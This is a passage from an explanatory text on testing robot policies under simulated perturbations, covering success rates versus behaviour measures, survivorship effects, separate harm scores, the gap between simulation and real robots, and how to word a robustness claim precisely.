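The policies had practically equal success rates, but π0.5 became slower and rougher and opened and closed its gripper much more. In one of its successful episodes, it dropped a bowl and picked it up again. Across all 63 combinations of policy, task set and perturbation, a larger loss of success tended to go with a larger change in these measures. The correlations were only moderate (0.40 to 0.56), so the success rate can't replace these measures.

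Looking only at successes can also mislead, because a perturbation changes which episodes succeed. In an invented example, a robot succeeds in all 100 undisturbed episodes. In 60 of them, it never drops the object and takes 10 seconds. In the other 40, it drops the object, picks it up again and takes 20 seconds, so the average is 14 seconds. In dim light, the episodes without a drop take 12 seconds, and the robot never recovers from a drop. The success rate falls to 60%, but the average duration of a success also falls, to 12 seconds. The robot therefore appears faster and more consistent, even though it fails more often and takes longer when it doesn't drop the object.

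Higham and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain some of their results. When the lighting changed in another set of tasks, gripper movement varied 28% less between π0.5's successful runs and 21% less between VLANeXt's. Alternatively, the lighting may have made the policies behave more uniformly, and their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the simulator allows paired runs, the tester can limit the comparison to pairs in which both runs succeeded. In the example, those 60 pairs would show the slowdown from 10 to 12 seconds. The tester has to report the success rate alongside this comparison, because the pairs leave out the 40 new failures.

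A reward can also leave out harm entirely. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and tested it in 14 conditions outside the training range. Two methods, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. The benchmark separately totals the strain on the arm's joint limits. SPiDR-PPO kept this total within the allowed limit in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none. If the tester scored only whether the drawer opened, the two methods would look equal on worst score, spread and average drop. A sweep therefore needs a separate score for any harm that matters.

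### From the simulator to the real robot

All the results in this section come from simulations, and Higham and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold on physical robots. A sweep's results carry over only if the simulated robot reacts to perturbations much as the real one does and the tested perturbations include those that occur in use. Hardware logs help identify those perturbations, but only for the quantities that were recorded.

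It is often hard to tell what has changed on a real robot. *A Unified Taxonomy* gives the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the observations look the same until the agent moves. A drop in performance in the field therefore can't simply be matched to a condition in the sweep.

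Controlled sweeps help separate the effects of conditions that occur together in the field. Suppose a delivery robot falls on a cold, wet evening, when the ground is slippery, its joints are stiff and its camera image is blurred. The field report can't separate the three causes. In a simulator, the tester can run all eight combinations of these conditions with the same starting postures and random numbers, and repeat them after every change to the policy. A field trial covers a real mixture of conditions, but only the one that occurs during the trial.

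A narrow sweep can justify rejecting a policy, but approving one takes evidence about the other conditions it will meet. If a policy fails at a noise level that is normal in use, and the simulator is accurate in this respect, that one result is enough to reject the claim that it copes with sensor noise. A good result at the same level removes only one reason for doubt.

### How to word a robustness claim

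*A Unified Taxonomy* recommends that a claim name which part of the task changed, how and when, and go no further. This matters because most studies test only a few kinds of change. None of the 11 studies that the paper classifies as examples tested a change in how the agent observes the world or in the software that runs the policy.

"Policy A is robust to distribution shift" has no support in its sweep. "Policy A is robust to sensor noise" is closer, but it leaves out the strength, the type of noise and what counts as robust. A sound claim replaces the word "robust" with the measured result. It says whether it concerns one policy or a training algorithm, describes the perturbation precisely enough for someone else to repeat it, and gives the baseline and the number of runs. It also includes the strengths at which the policy failed and lists the obvious conditions that nobody tested. For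 Policy A, it could read:

In simulation, one trained walking policy ran five episodes at each noise level on a 100-metre track. It averaged 95 metres without sensor noise. With new, independent Gaussian noise added to all 17 sensor readings at every time step, it averaged 91 metres at a standard deviation of 0.10. At 0.15 it averaged 72 metres and fell early in one episode, and at 0.20 it fell early in all five. The tests included no other perturbations, no combinations of perturbations, no changes in conditions during an episode and no physical robot.
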